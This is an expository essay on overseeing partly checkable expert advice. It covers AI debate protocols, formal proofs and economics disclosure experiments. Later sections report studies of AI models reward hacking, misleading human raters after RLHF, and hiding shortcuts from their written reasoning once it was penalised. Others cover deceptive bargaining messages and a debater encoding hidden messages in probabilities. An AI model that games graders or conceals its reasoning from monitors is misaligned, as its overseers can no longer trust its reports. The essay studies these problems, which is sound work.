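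Later work measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of symbols the judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of symbols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise treats human judgment as an oracle that the protocol should consult as rarely as possible.

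### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can refute Alice only if he can find her error. In experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020, dishonest debaters learned to break an easy question into parts so difficult that their opponents couldn't locate the flaw, even when they knew there was one. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. If Alice's argument has 100 steps and Bob has no idea which is false, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one, no better than the organizer who checks the schedule at random.

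Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, object that this gives up the main attraction of debate, the debaters' ability to go straight to the disputed point. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works.

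In their alternative, Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to say how likely each is. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim. If she can't find a wrong probability, Bob wins.

Suppose again that one of Alice's 100 steps is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each step is 99% likely to be true. Alice can't improve on that estimate, because for all she knows any step could be the false one. Her ignorance protected her in an ordinary debate, but here it counts against her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't improve on, using not much more computation than she does.

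The drawback is that Bob can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. If a conclusion requires all 100 steps to be true, Bob can leave it in doubt by giving each step a 99% chance of being true, even when every step is true. This doesn't work against an argument that needs only 90 of the 100 steps, whichever they are. At 99% each, the expected number of false steps is one, so the chance that more than ten are false is at most 1 in 11.

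Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the sturdier arguments stable, and their method accepts a true claim only if Alice can find a stable argument for it. They corrected the definition in a 2026 version, after three of them found an error in the main theorem. Rejecting fragile arguments is safer, but some true claims may have only fragile arguments to support them.

Robustness plays a similar role in Chen and colleagues' protocols. In both theories, the overseer can check very little because the conclusion doesn't depend on any single step. The methods exclude arguments that do depend on a single step, which are the ones an expert could gain most from, since one lie would be enough.

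### What the experiments on debate have found

Tests with language models suggest that a rival helps most when it can show the judge information the judge doesn't already have. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which debates improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could draw on a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

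In their own experiment, the debaters had no special documents. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether the United States once had a working market for supersonic flights. The judges included 507 people without expertise in these subjects, across several versions of the experiment. Each judge chose between two statements before reading an exchange and again afterward.

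After a debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 58%. It went from 51% to 49% after a conversation with a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting improved from 46% to 65%.

These results favor debate, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started ten points lower than the other group. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could easily be due to chance. Among language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could also be due to chance.

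In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming or logic problems. The critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two.

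In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarized its objections as testimony instead of testing them. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

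A rival can also mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic during training raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held up. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

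At first, however, the critic learned to write ever longer objections and won almost every case, whether or not the solution was correct, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Lipman and Seppi's lawyer can't refute a true figure, because no documents exist that contradict it. A critic who doesn't have to produce evidence can attack a correct answer as easily as a false one, so the outcome depends on whether the judge can tell the difference.

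### A correct verdict can still mislead

Holland and colleagues point out that even when a debate reaches the right outcome, the debaters can choose how to win it. Suppose a judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater who also wants the judge to blame the maintenance department can prove the bridge is unsafe using only true statements about neglect, and leave out equally good evidence that has nothing to do with maintenance.

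In doubly-efficient debate, one debater states a probability at every step. The rules must tolerate small errors, so the debater can shift each probability slightly up or down to encode a hidden message. A single shift carries almost no information, but over many steps the information grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift's size. A debater who makes shifts a tenth as large therefore needs a hundred times as many steps to convey the same message.

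As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the rival object to a persistent drift across many steps. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal shading one-tenth as large as a single step would, though the judge has to examine more of the debate. The remedy doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true arguments to present, as in the bridge example. Their results are mathematical, and they did not test whether AI systems behave this way.

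### Proofs that a computer can check

If the expert can state its whole argument formally, the overseer may not need to sample it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the overseer can run it without understanding the proof.

Researchers already use proof assistants on the theory of debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, for example, has a Lean version of one of its theorems. The expert can also start with an informal proof. Zhang and colleagues mention a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which turns an informal proof into formal subgoals that a proof assistant checks exactly.

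The same method works for software. A proof can cover every input a program might receive, whereas a tester can try only some.

But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one that matters. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It wouldn't show whether the program can crash on larger inputs or whether it gives the right answers.

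A biased expert can exploit this gap. Suppose a foundation wants a program that ranks applications by score, and the adviser delivers one with a proof that its output is always in the correct order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the original claim in ordinary language.

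Definitions need the same checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to change their definition of a stable argument because the first one led to an error in their main theorem. A proof assistant can expose such an error, but it can't check whether the new definition matches what people mean by a stable argument.

A formal proof is hard evidence, so an overseer can read a carefully limited theorem the way Grossman's buyer reads a box labeled "at least six". If the expert proves a property for inputs up to a certain size and could easily have proved it for larger ones, the overseer should suspect that the property fails beyond that size. This inference is weaker when larger cases are much harder to prove.

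It is safer for the overseer to write the statement before the expert starts work. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so the overseer can focus on getting it right. An overseer that can't read formal statements can ask a rival for a useless program that still satisfies the statement. One example, such as a program that always returns an empty list, is enough to show that the statement is too weak.

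### Which advice each method can cover

| Kind of advice | Random look-ups | A rival | A machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation from agreed data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How a program behaves on every input | Only in a rewritten formal proof | If the rival can find an input that fails | Yes |
| A long document that people must judge passage by passage | If a few bad passages don't change the conclusion | If the rival can find the bad passage | No |
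| A summary of records that the overseer can open | If a false summary must contain many errors | If the rival can quote the record | No |
| A claim that no contrary evidence exists | No | If the rival holds some | No |
| A forecast | Only for the calculations and data behind it | Only for the calculations and data behind it | Only for the calculations behind it |
| A question of taste or contested values | No | No | No |

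These methods also assume that the underlying records are accurate. A proof that a budget adds up doesn't show that its prices are real, and a quotation can match a source that is wrong. A rival with another supplier's price list can sometimes use it to check the prices.

Most advice combines several of the kinds in the table. An adviser who supports a new clinic might submit a budget, a summary of trial results and a forecast of how many patients will come. The foundation can have a computer check the budget and a rival check the summary. Even if both are sound, the adviser can still get a larger grant by raising the forecast, which nobody can refute before the clinic opens.

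## Do people disclose, doubt and check as the theory predicts?

The remedies described so far assume that experts know when disclosure benefits them and that overseers draw the right conclusion when evidence is missing. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play simple versions of the games. In these experiments, experts disclose most of their good news and hide much of the rest, and overseers assume the hidden news is better than it is.

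### Guessing a hidden number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling argument with 324 people, who each played 45 rounds. In each round, a computer gave the expert a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The expert could show the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The overseer then guessed the number, with half-points allowed. Partners changed at random between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

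An overseer earned 110 points for an exact guess, 90 for a guess off by 1, and 57 for a guess off by 2. The expert's points depended only on how high the overseer's guess was. The expert earned 110 points for a guess of 5 and 17 for a guess of 2, but lost 29 for a guess of 1. Participants earned $26.60 on average.

If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, experts would show every number above 1, and overseers would guess 1 whenever an expert showed nothing. The table compares this prediction with results from two of the three versions of the experiment. In one, people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In the other, roles changed at random, and both players saw the true number and the guess after each round.

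| Expert's number | Shown in theory | Shown without feedback | Shown with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any share | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 82% | 85% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 95% |

Without feedback, overseers guessed 2.24 on average when experts stayed silent, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.73. When Jin and colleagues asked experts what overseers guessed in these cases, the experts' average answer was 2.27, close to the actual average. An expert with a 2 therefore had good reason to hide it, since the expected guess after silence was higher.

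Overseers could still learn a lot from disclosure. If every overseer had made the average guess after silence, disclosure would have reduced their squared error by about 81% compared with having no information. If they had interpreted silence correctly, the reduction would have been 86%. Most of the remaining error came from experts withholding numbers, though experts might have done so less often if overseers had been more suspicious.

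Repeated feedback nearly eliminated the overseers' mistake. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, they guessed 1.50 after silence when the truth was 1.46. Overseers without feedback still guessed 2.18 when the truth was 1.59. Changing roles does not explain the difference, because a third group that changed roles without feedback guessed 2.09 when the truth was 1.67.

To help, the feedback had to be about the overseer's own mistakes. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often experts in their session had shown and hidden each number. Participants could have worked out from this what silence meant, but their guesses did not improve over the next five rounds. What people learn from feedback may also not carry over to new situations. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying Xue Li and Burkhard Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned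 with one set of possible facts to another.

### Why overseers trust silence

Some overseers may have misunderstood the game. A few guessed wrong even when the expert showed them the number, and Jin and colleagues used those errors to estimate how often overseers were confused or being generous to the expert. In the group with fixed roles, about 11% of overseers' guesses looked random and about 3% looked generous. Together, confusion and generosity explained less than half of the error in overseers' guesses when the expert stayed silent.

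The model fit the data much better once it allowed for naive overseers, who treat a hidden number as equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. The group's beliefs as a whole are consistent with any weight on complete naivety from 4% to 59%. Most individuals were near one extreme or the other, so the average combines the guesses of people who understood what silence implied with those of people who ignored it.

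When Jin and colleagues multiplied the rewards by ten for one more decision, overseers' guesses were still about as far from the best guess as before.

Overseers also underestimated how often experts showed a 2 or a 3. They believed that experts without feedback showed a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true figure was 42%. Someone who thinks that experts often hide decent numbers will not be very alarmed when an expert shows nothing.

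Montero and Sheth (2021), in *Naivety about hidden information*, confirmed this with 303 people, who were paid for both accurate beliefs and good guesses. Each expert faced two overseers, and nobody received feedback. When the expert stayed silent, overseers guessed 2.22 on average. Their stated beliefs implied a guess of 2.15, and the correct figure was 1.92. About three-quarters of their error therefore came from mistaken beliefs about experts, and the rest from guessing higher than those beliefs justified.

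Montero and Sheth also tried two changes that might have made the problem easier. In one version, the two overseers could chat for a minute before guessing. In another, the instructions described the expert as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected the guesses. The chats seem to have contained little useful reasoning, since only 70 of 2,302 messages plausibly explained why an expert would hide a number. Pairs who discussed such reasons guessed slightly lower, but the evidence for this is weak.

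Another possible explanation is that people struggle to reason about evidence they do not see. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tried to make missing evidence more conspicuous. They ran the number game with 120 students, half with one number and half with two. An expert with two numbers could show both, one or neither. We might expect an overseer who sees one number next to a blank space to ask why the expert left it blank.

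Experts expected this. They thought overseers would guess 1.97 for each number if the experts showed neither, but 1.75 for the hidden number if the experts showed only the other. Experts disclosed 33% of their 1s and 2s when they had two numbers and 17% when they had only one.

The overseers did not become more suspicious. Their average guess for hidden numbers was 2.58 in the two-number game and 2.25 in the one-number game, while the disclosure rates imply true averages of about 1.9 and 1.8. Experts therefore revealed more because they expected overseers to be more suspicious than they were. Farina and Leccese gave no feedback, and experts who could see the guesses might soon have learned to hide more.

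### Experts make mistakes too

Experts, as well as overseers, contribute to incomplete disclosure. In Montero and Sheth's experiment, experts with a 3 hid it about a third of the time, even though overseers guessed only 2.2 on average when experts stayed silent. Experts hid their number about a quarter of the time even when it was higher than the guess they expected after silence. Montero and Sheth estimate that experts were further from their best strategy than overseers were.

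Farina and Leccese mention a 2015 study by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann in which a computer played the overseer, so the overseer could not be naive. The experts still did not disclose everything. The information was sensitive and concerned their health, which may have made them more reluctant. Still, even a perfectly skeptical overseer should not expect human experts to disclose everything.

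### Checking one claim out of two

An overseer who doubts silence too little might do better if it can inspect part of a claim. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested this in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, with 540 people playing a game based on Glazer and Rubinstein's model, in which the overseer can make only one check. Each expert saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told the overseer both values, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in half of the sessions, and at least 9 in the other half.

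The overseer had to accept or reject the hand, and earned 50 pence for accepting a good one or rejecting a bad one. The expert earned 50 pence whenever the overseer accepted. In some sessions, the overseer saw neither card before deciding. In others, the overseer chose one card to inspect after hearing the expert's claim, or the expert chose which card to reveal.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The rows marked "in theory" show the share an overseer could achieve by ignoring the expert and the share it would achieve in the best equilibrium with one visible card.

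| What the overseer sees | Good hands total at least 11 | Good hands total at least 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither card, claims ignored (in theory) | 56% | 66% |
| Neither card | 52% | 64% |
| One random card, claims ignored (in theory) | 75% | 77% |
| A card the expert chooses | 77% | 83% |
| A card the overseer chooses | 78% | 87% |
| One card, best equilibrium (in theory) | 81% | 89% |

Seeing one card raised accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points. An overseer who looked at a random card and ignored the claims would have been right about three-quarters of the time, so much of this gain came from the card itself. The claims added only two or three points when a hand needed a total of 11 to count as good, and six to ten points when it needed 9.

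Without a visible card, the experts' claims did not help overseers. Some experts with bad hands admitted it, so an overseer who responded perfectly to the claims could have been right 63% of the time in the harder version. Real overseers were right only 52% of the time, slightly less often than if they had rejected every hand.

Whether the overseer or the expert chose the card made no statistically significant difference. Accuracy was slightly higher when the overseer chose, and with only eight independent groups for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

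The two arrangements helped in different ways. In the harder version, when experts chose which card to reveal, those who claimed a good hand revealed their higher card 96% of the time, and overseers mostly judged the card by how high it was. When overseers chose, they inspected the card with the higher claim only 65% of the time. They saw lower cards as a result, but they caught a false statement in 30% of cases, compared with less than 4% when experts chose. Burdea and colleagues calculate that an overseer should always inspect the card with the higher claim, and accept only if the claim is true and the card is high enough.

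Overseers handled lies much better than missing evidence. When they caught a false statement, they rejected the hand at least 93% of the time, and about nine in ten of those hands were bad. But in the harder version, when an expert claimed a good hand and revealed a 6, overseers accepted more than 40% of the time, although rejecting would have paid better. They seem to have thought too little about why the expert had not revealed the other card.

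Two features of the experiment probably made the overseers' task easier. The overseers saw both true cards after every round, so they could learn from their mistakes. The experts also had to make a definite claim about each card, whereas an expert who can leave a point out may avoid telling a lie that a check would catch.

### Does it help to ban false statements?

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, compared experts who were allowed to lie and experts who could only tell the truth or stay silent. 384 students played 25 rounds in which a ball was drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The overseer earned $2 for correctly guessing the ball's color, and the expert earned $2 whenever the overseer guessed red.

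Before the draw, the expert announced how it would report each color. After seeing the ball, it could secretly change this plan, but there was a known chance that it would be held to the original. The expert, not the overseer, makes this commitment, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

Fréchette and colleagues gave a score from 0 to 1 for how much experts revealed. The score is the correlation between the ball's color and the guess an ideal overseer would make from the experts' reports.

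| Chance that the plan binds | No lies: theory | No lies: observed | Lies allowed: theory | Lies allowed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The ban on lies had almost the full effect that the theory predicts when the plan rarely bound the expert. It should have made no difference when the plan was always binding, because an expert who can't lie can still make silence persuasive. The expert can plan to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. A ball the expert is silent about is then equally likely to be red or blue, which is just enough to justify guessing red.

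Many experts did not exploit this possibility. They kept showing red balls when they couldn't lie, which revealed more than they needed to, and did not use their commitment to make their reports credible enough when they could. Fréchette and colleagues call this "commitment blindness", because these experts behave as if their plans did not bind them. Real overseers got less from the reports than ideal ones would have, but their guesses still tracked the true color more closely when experts couldn't lie. With full commitment, the correlation between the true color and their actual guesses was 0.68 when experts couldn't lie and 0.22 when they could.

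An overseer may therefore gain more from a ban on false statements than the theory predicts. But part of that gain comes from experts who did not see how they could benefit from staying silent, and more skilled experts might not make that mistake.

### When an overseer's promise helps

Human experts also depart from the theory in a way that makes commitment useful to the overseer. According to Hart, Kremer and Perry, an overseer in an evidence game gains nothing by committing in advance to what it will pay for each piece of evidence. Osun and Ozbay (2025) tested this prediction in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment* and found that commitment made the overseer's payments more accurate and raised the experts' average reward.

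Their explanation is that some people dislike deceiving others, and so reveal unfavorable evidence even if it lowers their reward. An overseer who can commit can take advantage of this. In the earlier example, the dean pays silent professors 50 because the dean can't tell those with no evidence, worth 60, from those hiding bad news, worth 30. Suppose professors with bad news would give up as much as 15 in salary to avoid hiding it.

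Without commitment, professors gain 20 by hiding bad news, so they still hide it, and the dean's mean squared error is 150. If the dean commits to paying 40 for bad news and 55 for silence, professors gain only 15 by hiding bad news and are willing to tell the truth, so the error falls to 37.5. The dean has to commit in advance because, after seeing bad news, the dean would rather pay 30.

This benefit depends on the expert disliking deception. The promise would not make an expert who doesn't mind deceiving others reveal bad news, and it could even make the dean's payments less accurate.

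### Restaurants, salad dressing and films

Evidence from real markets shows similar patterns, though it is harder to interpret. Montero and Sheth describe a study of salad dressing labels that Alan Mathios published in 2000. Producers almost always disclosed the fat content of low-fat dressings, but only for about 60% of medium-fat dressings and 9% of high-fat ones. These rates resemble the disclosure rates for high, middle and low numbers in the laboratory.

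The labels show what producers withheld, but not how shoppers interpreted the missing information. Some shoppers may not have cared about fat, and others may have preferred a richer dressing. A producer with such customers could leave fat content off the label without relying on anyone to misinterpret the omission.

Restaurant hygiene ratings are closer to the number game, because nearly everyone prefers a clean kitchen and an official inspector sets the rating. Restaurants in England can choose whether to display theirs. In a 2019 survey that Montero and Sheth cite, 62% of respondents associated a missing rating with poor hygiene, 17% thought nobody had inspected the restaurant, and 9% thought the owner had not got round to displaying the rating.

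Most people therefore draw a negative conclusion from a missing rating. The survey does not show whether their conclusion is negative enough, since it did not compare their opinions with the ratings that restaurants withheld. The respondents who suspected that there had been no inspection may also have been reasoning correctly. In Dye's model, silence is a weaker sign of bad news when the evidence may not exist.

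Films offer a more direct test of what audiences infer. Jin and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, who compared films that distributors showed to critics before release with films that they withheld. The withheld films tended to be worse, and audiences did not seem to fully allow for this. But distributors may withhold films whose audiences take little notice of critics anyway, so a film's success when released without reviews does not prove that its audience was naive.

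In all three markets, many sellers face many customers, and the sellers can respond to both alert and inattentive ones. A foundation with one adviser can't count on other, more alert customers to discipline the adviser. But it can ask the adviser a direct question, which someone buying salad dressing usually can't do.

### Which remedies work for a trusting overseer?

Voluntary disclosure can still work well when people are moderately inclined to trust silence. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, overseers who had fixed roles and got no feedback guessed about 40% of the way from the true average of the hidden numbers to 3, the guess they would have made if silence had meant nothing. Suppose the foundation makes the same proportional error, every adviser has a certificate, and advisers know how the foundation responds to silence. The foundation then gives 0.29 after silence instead of nothing.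 Advisers whose projects merit less than that hide their certificates, and the foundation's loss is 0.008, 91% below its loss with no information.

If one adviser in ten has no certificate, the same error raises the loss from 0.019 to 0.024. The foundation could avoid interpreting silence by giving nothing to anyone who shows no certificate, but this strict rule does better than its lenient judgment only if fewer than about one adviser in twenty lacks a certificate.

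Trusting an expert does more damage when the expert can choose from a large collection of evidence. An overseer who forgets the trials it wasn't shown will mistake the best three of twenty for strong evidence, when they are almost no evidence at all. Fishman and Hagerty's agreed order of disclosure is also risky for such an overseer, because the overseer must remember to treat each skipped attribute as bad. Requiring a certain number of successes is safer if someone who understands the problem sets the number in advance, because the overseer then only has to count.

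Milgrom and Roberts showed that a rival expert with the same evidence protects even an overseer who never learns to be suspicious when an expert stays silent. But the overseer still has to understand the evidence the rival presents.

Feedback can teach overseers to be more suspicious, but only if they learn the truth soon after the decision. A foundation that waits ten years to learn whether its projects succeeded will get little feedback. It could learn faster by checking a random sample of past applications for information the advisers withheld.

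People respond more strongly to a lie than to an omission, and the foundation can also use this by asking specific questions and checking some of the answers. An adviser with a failed trial must then admit the failure, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that a check might expose.

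## What do AI advisors do when only part of what they say can be checked?

In the theory, experts choose the report that serves them best, given how the overseer will respond. A language model's reports depend largely on its training, in which a developer rewards some answers and adjusts the model to produce more like them. The person or system grading those answers is therefore also an overseer, and what that grader can check affects how the model later reports to its users.

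### Rewarding what a rater can see

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose a rater approves 90% of correct answers to hard questions and 40% of wrong ones. Training then favors correct answers. But if the rater approves 95% of the wrong answers that include confident explanations and invented details, training favors those over correct answers. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because the reward depends only on what the rater notices.

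For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

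Leon Lang and colleagues worked out the theory in the same year, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a user grades an assistant but sees only part of what it does. The assistant may learn to hide failures, for example by suppressing the error messages when it fails to install a program. It may also learn to waste effort showing off its successes, for example by producing long logs the user doesn't need. A user who treated missing error logs as a sign of failure would remove the reward for hiding them.

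Later work found the same problem when a model does the grading. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver that learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker model accepted.

### Punishing a model for what it discloses

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. A model's reasoning might mention, for example, that its program passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a reward hack.

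Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

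If the signs of hacking give a reasonably accurate count of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing hacking in the other run, though the evidence comes from a single pair of runs.

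The model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, so the penalty made honesty less rewarding. Under the deterrence condition, such a penalty can greatly increase the share of lies that must be detected to keep an adviser honest. In the earlier example, an adviser who gets 0.8 for the truth, 1 for an accepted lie and 0 for a caught one stays honest if the foundation detects 20% of lies. If the foundation fines the adviser 0.5 for what it admits, the adviser gets only 0.3 for the truth, and the foundation has to detect 70% of lies.

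Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the training run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still penalize shortcuts it finds in the solutions themselves, since a model can't avoid that penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of its reasoning.

### When candor costs the model something

In the Crawford and Sobel game, the eight models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly stated the fact plus their bias, which revealed everything they knew. But they would have done worse by being vague, because the researchers assumed an overseer who had already learned to correct for the bias. With such an overseer, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 by revealing the exact fact and 0.050 by naming one of the two equilibrium categories. The experiment therefore can't show what these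 models would do if they could gain by being vague.

Even a user who took the models' numbers at face value would do fairly well. At a bias of 0.12, the user's decision would be 0.12 too high, for a loss of 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium.

Models behave differently in bargaining, where hiding information can be profitable. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models trade ordinary goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and neither can prove its limit to the other. Both send an offer and a message each round, for up to six rounds. They trade at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks. In some games, one side knows both limits and the other knows only its own.

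GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of the informed side's messages from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means fully helpful even against its own interest. When only one side knew both price limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, whichever model played it. The uninformed side was fairly trusting, with average credulity scores between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 4. In another game, where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

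The misleading messages didn't lead to better prices. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer who didn't know the seller's limit captured 70% of the gains from trade, compared with 52% when both sides knew everything. Uninformed players opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit about two-thirds of the time, and informed players tended to concede. But the same model played both sides in these games, and a different opponent might not have conceded so easily.

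Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its own profit as the reward and no reward or penalty for deception. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the good was worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money by trading.

When the researchers blocked the messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that the buyer had learned to profit from its messages. The trained seller relied mainly on aggressive offers.

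A second language model, used as a judge, ranked the experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 but applied a different threshold between misleading and lying. The comparisons between experiments are therefore more reliable than the exact scores. Each game was also a single encounter, so dishonesty could not lose a player future business, and nobody could check claims or punish false ones.

### A trader under random audits

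*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studied what happens when an overseer can check some of a model's claims. One GPT-4.1 agent, the trader, proposes financial positions, and another, the risk manager, approves or rejects them. The trader attaches four claims in a fixed format, covering its purpose, its confidence and whether two measures of risk are within their limits. The manager audits a random share of proposals, comparing between one and four of the claims in each with the true data.

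When the manager audited 30% of proposals and checked all four claims in each, about 1% of the proposals it approved broke the limits. When it instead checked one randomly chosen claim in each audited proposal, the share was 0.6%. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a single random check deters misreporting throughout the report.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the manager never audited. The audits were also too rare to deter a trader that cared only about its reward. In the basic version, the trader gains 1 if the manager approves a bad proposal and loses 2 if an audit exposes it. If we ignore the small penalty for writing a report, the manager has to detect a third of false reports to remove the trader's incentive to lie, which it can't do by auditing only 30% of proposals.

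Another version raised the gain to 2 and cut the loss to 1, so the manager would have had to detect two-thirds of false reports. Only 0.4% of approved proposals were bad. GPT-4.1 may have been honest for reasons unrelated to the audits, or the fixed format may have left it little room to mislead.

Attaching checkable claims made a much bigger difference than checking them. About half of the proposals were within the limits but close to them. The manager approved more than 96% of these when the trader attached claims, and at most about 9% when it attached none. The manager's instructions were to reject doubtful proposals that came without claims, so the result shows how much such a strict rule can hurt honest experts. It doesn't show whether a language model would draw a skeptical conclusion from missing claims without being told to.

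### What reviewers miss in medical notes

The risk manager knew in advance which four claims to expect, but in ordinary writing, an AI system can leave out facts that the overseer never thinks to ask about. Researchers have studied this problem in AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The scribes have no known motive to mislead, so these studies are mainly useful as evidence about the reviewers.

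In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different developers checked 5,898 of these against the transcripts. The researchers told the two models to reject any possible error they could reasonably dispute, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 errors, with at least one in 31% of the notes. For example, two of the products recorded physical examinations in consultations held by telephone.

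| Suspected error | Cases reviewed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Fact missing from the note | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but it can confirm an omission only by deciding what the note should have contained.

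The panel's low confirmation rate for omissions doesn't mean that it overlooked hundreds of serious ones. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 omissions that the panel had rejected. The model judged 65% of them unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and found that another 25% were stated elsewhere in the note. The panel confirmed 15.3% of the omissions it considered highly important, about the same as its rate for important errors of every kind.

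The reviewers' instructions had a much larger effect. In a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, one of the models confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Two clinicians, working on separate samples, upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the errors the panel had confirmed. They also judged all 13 rejected complaints in their samples to be genuine, so by their standard the true error rate is probably well above 31%.

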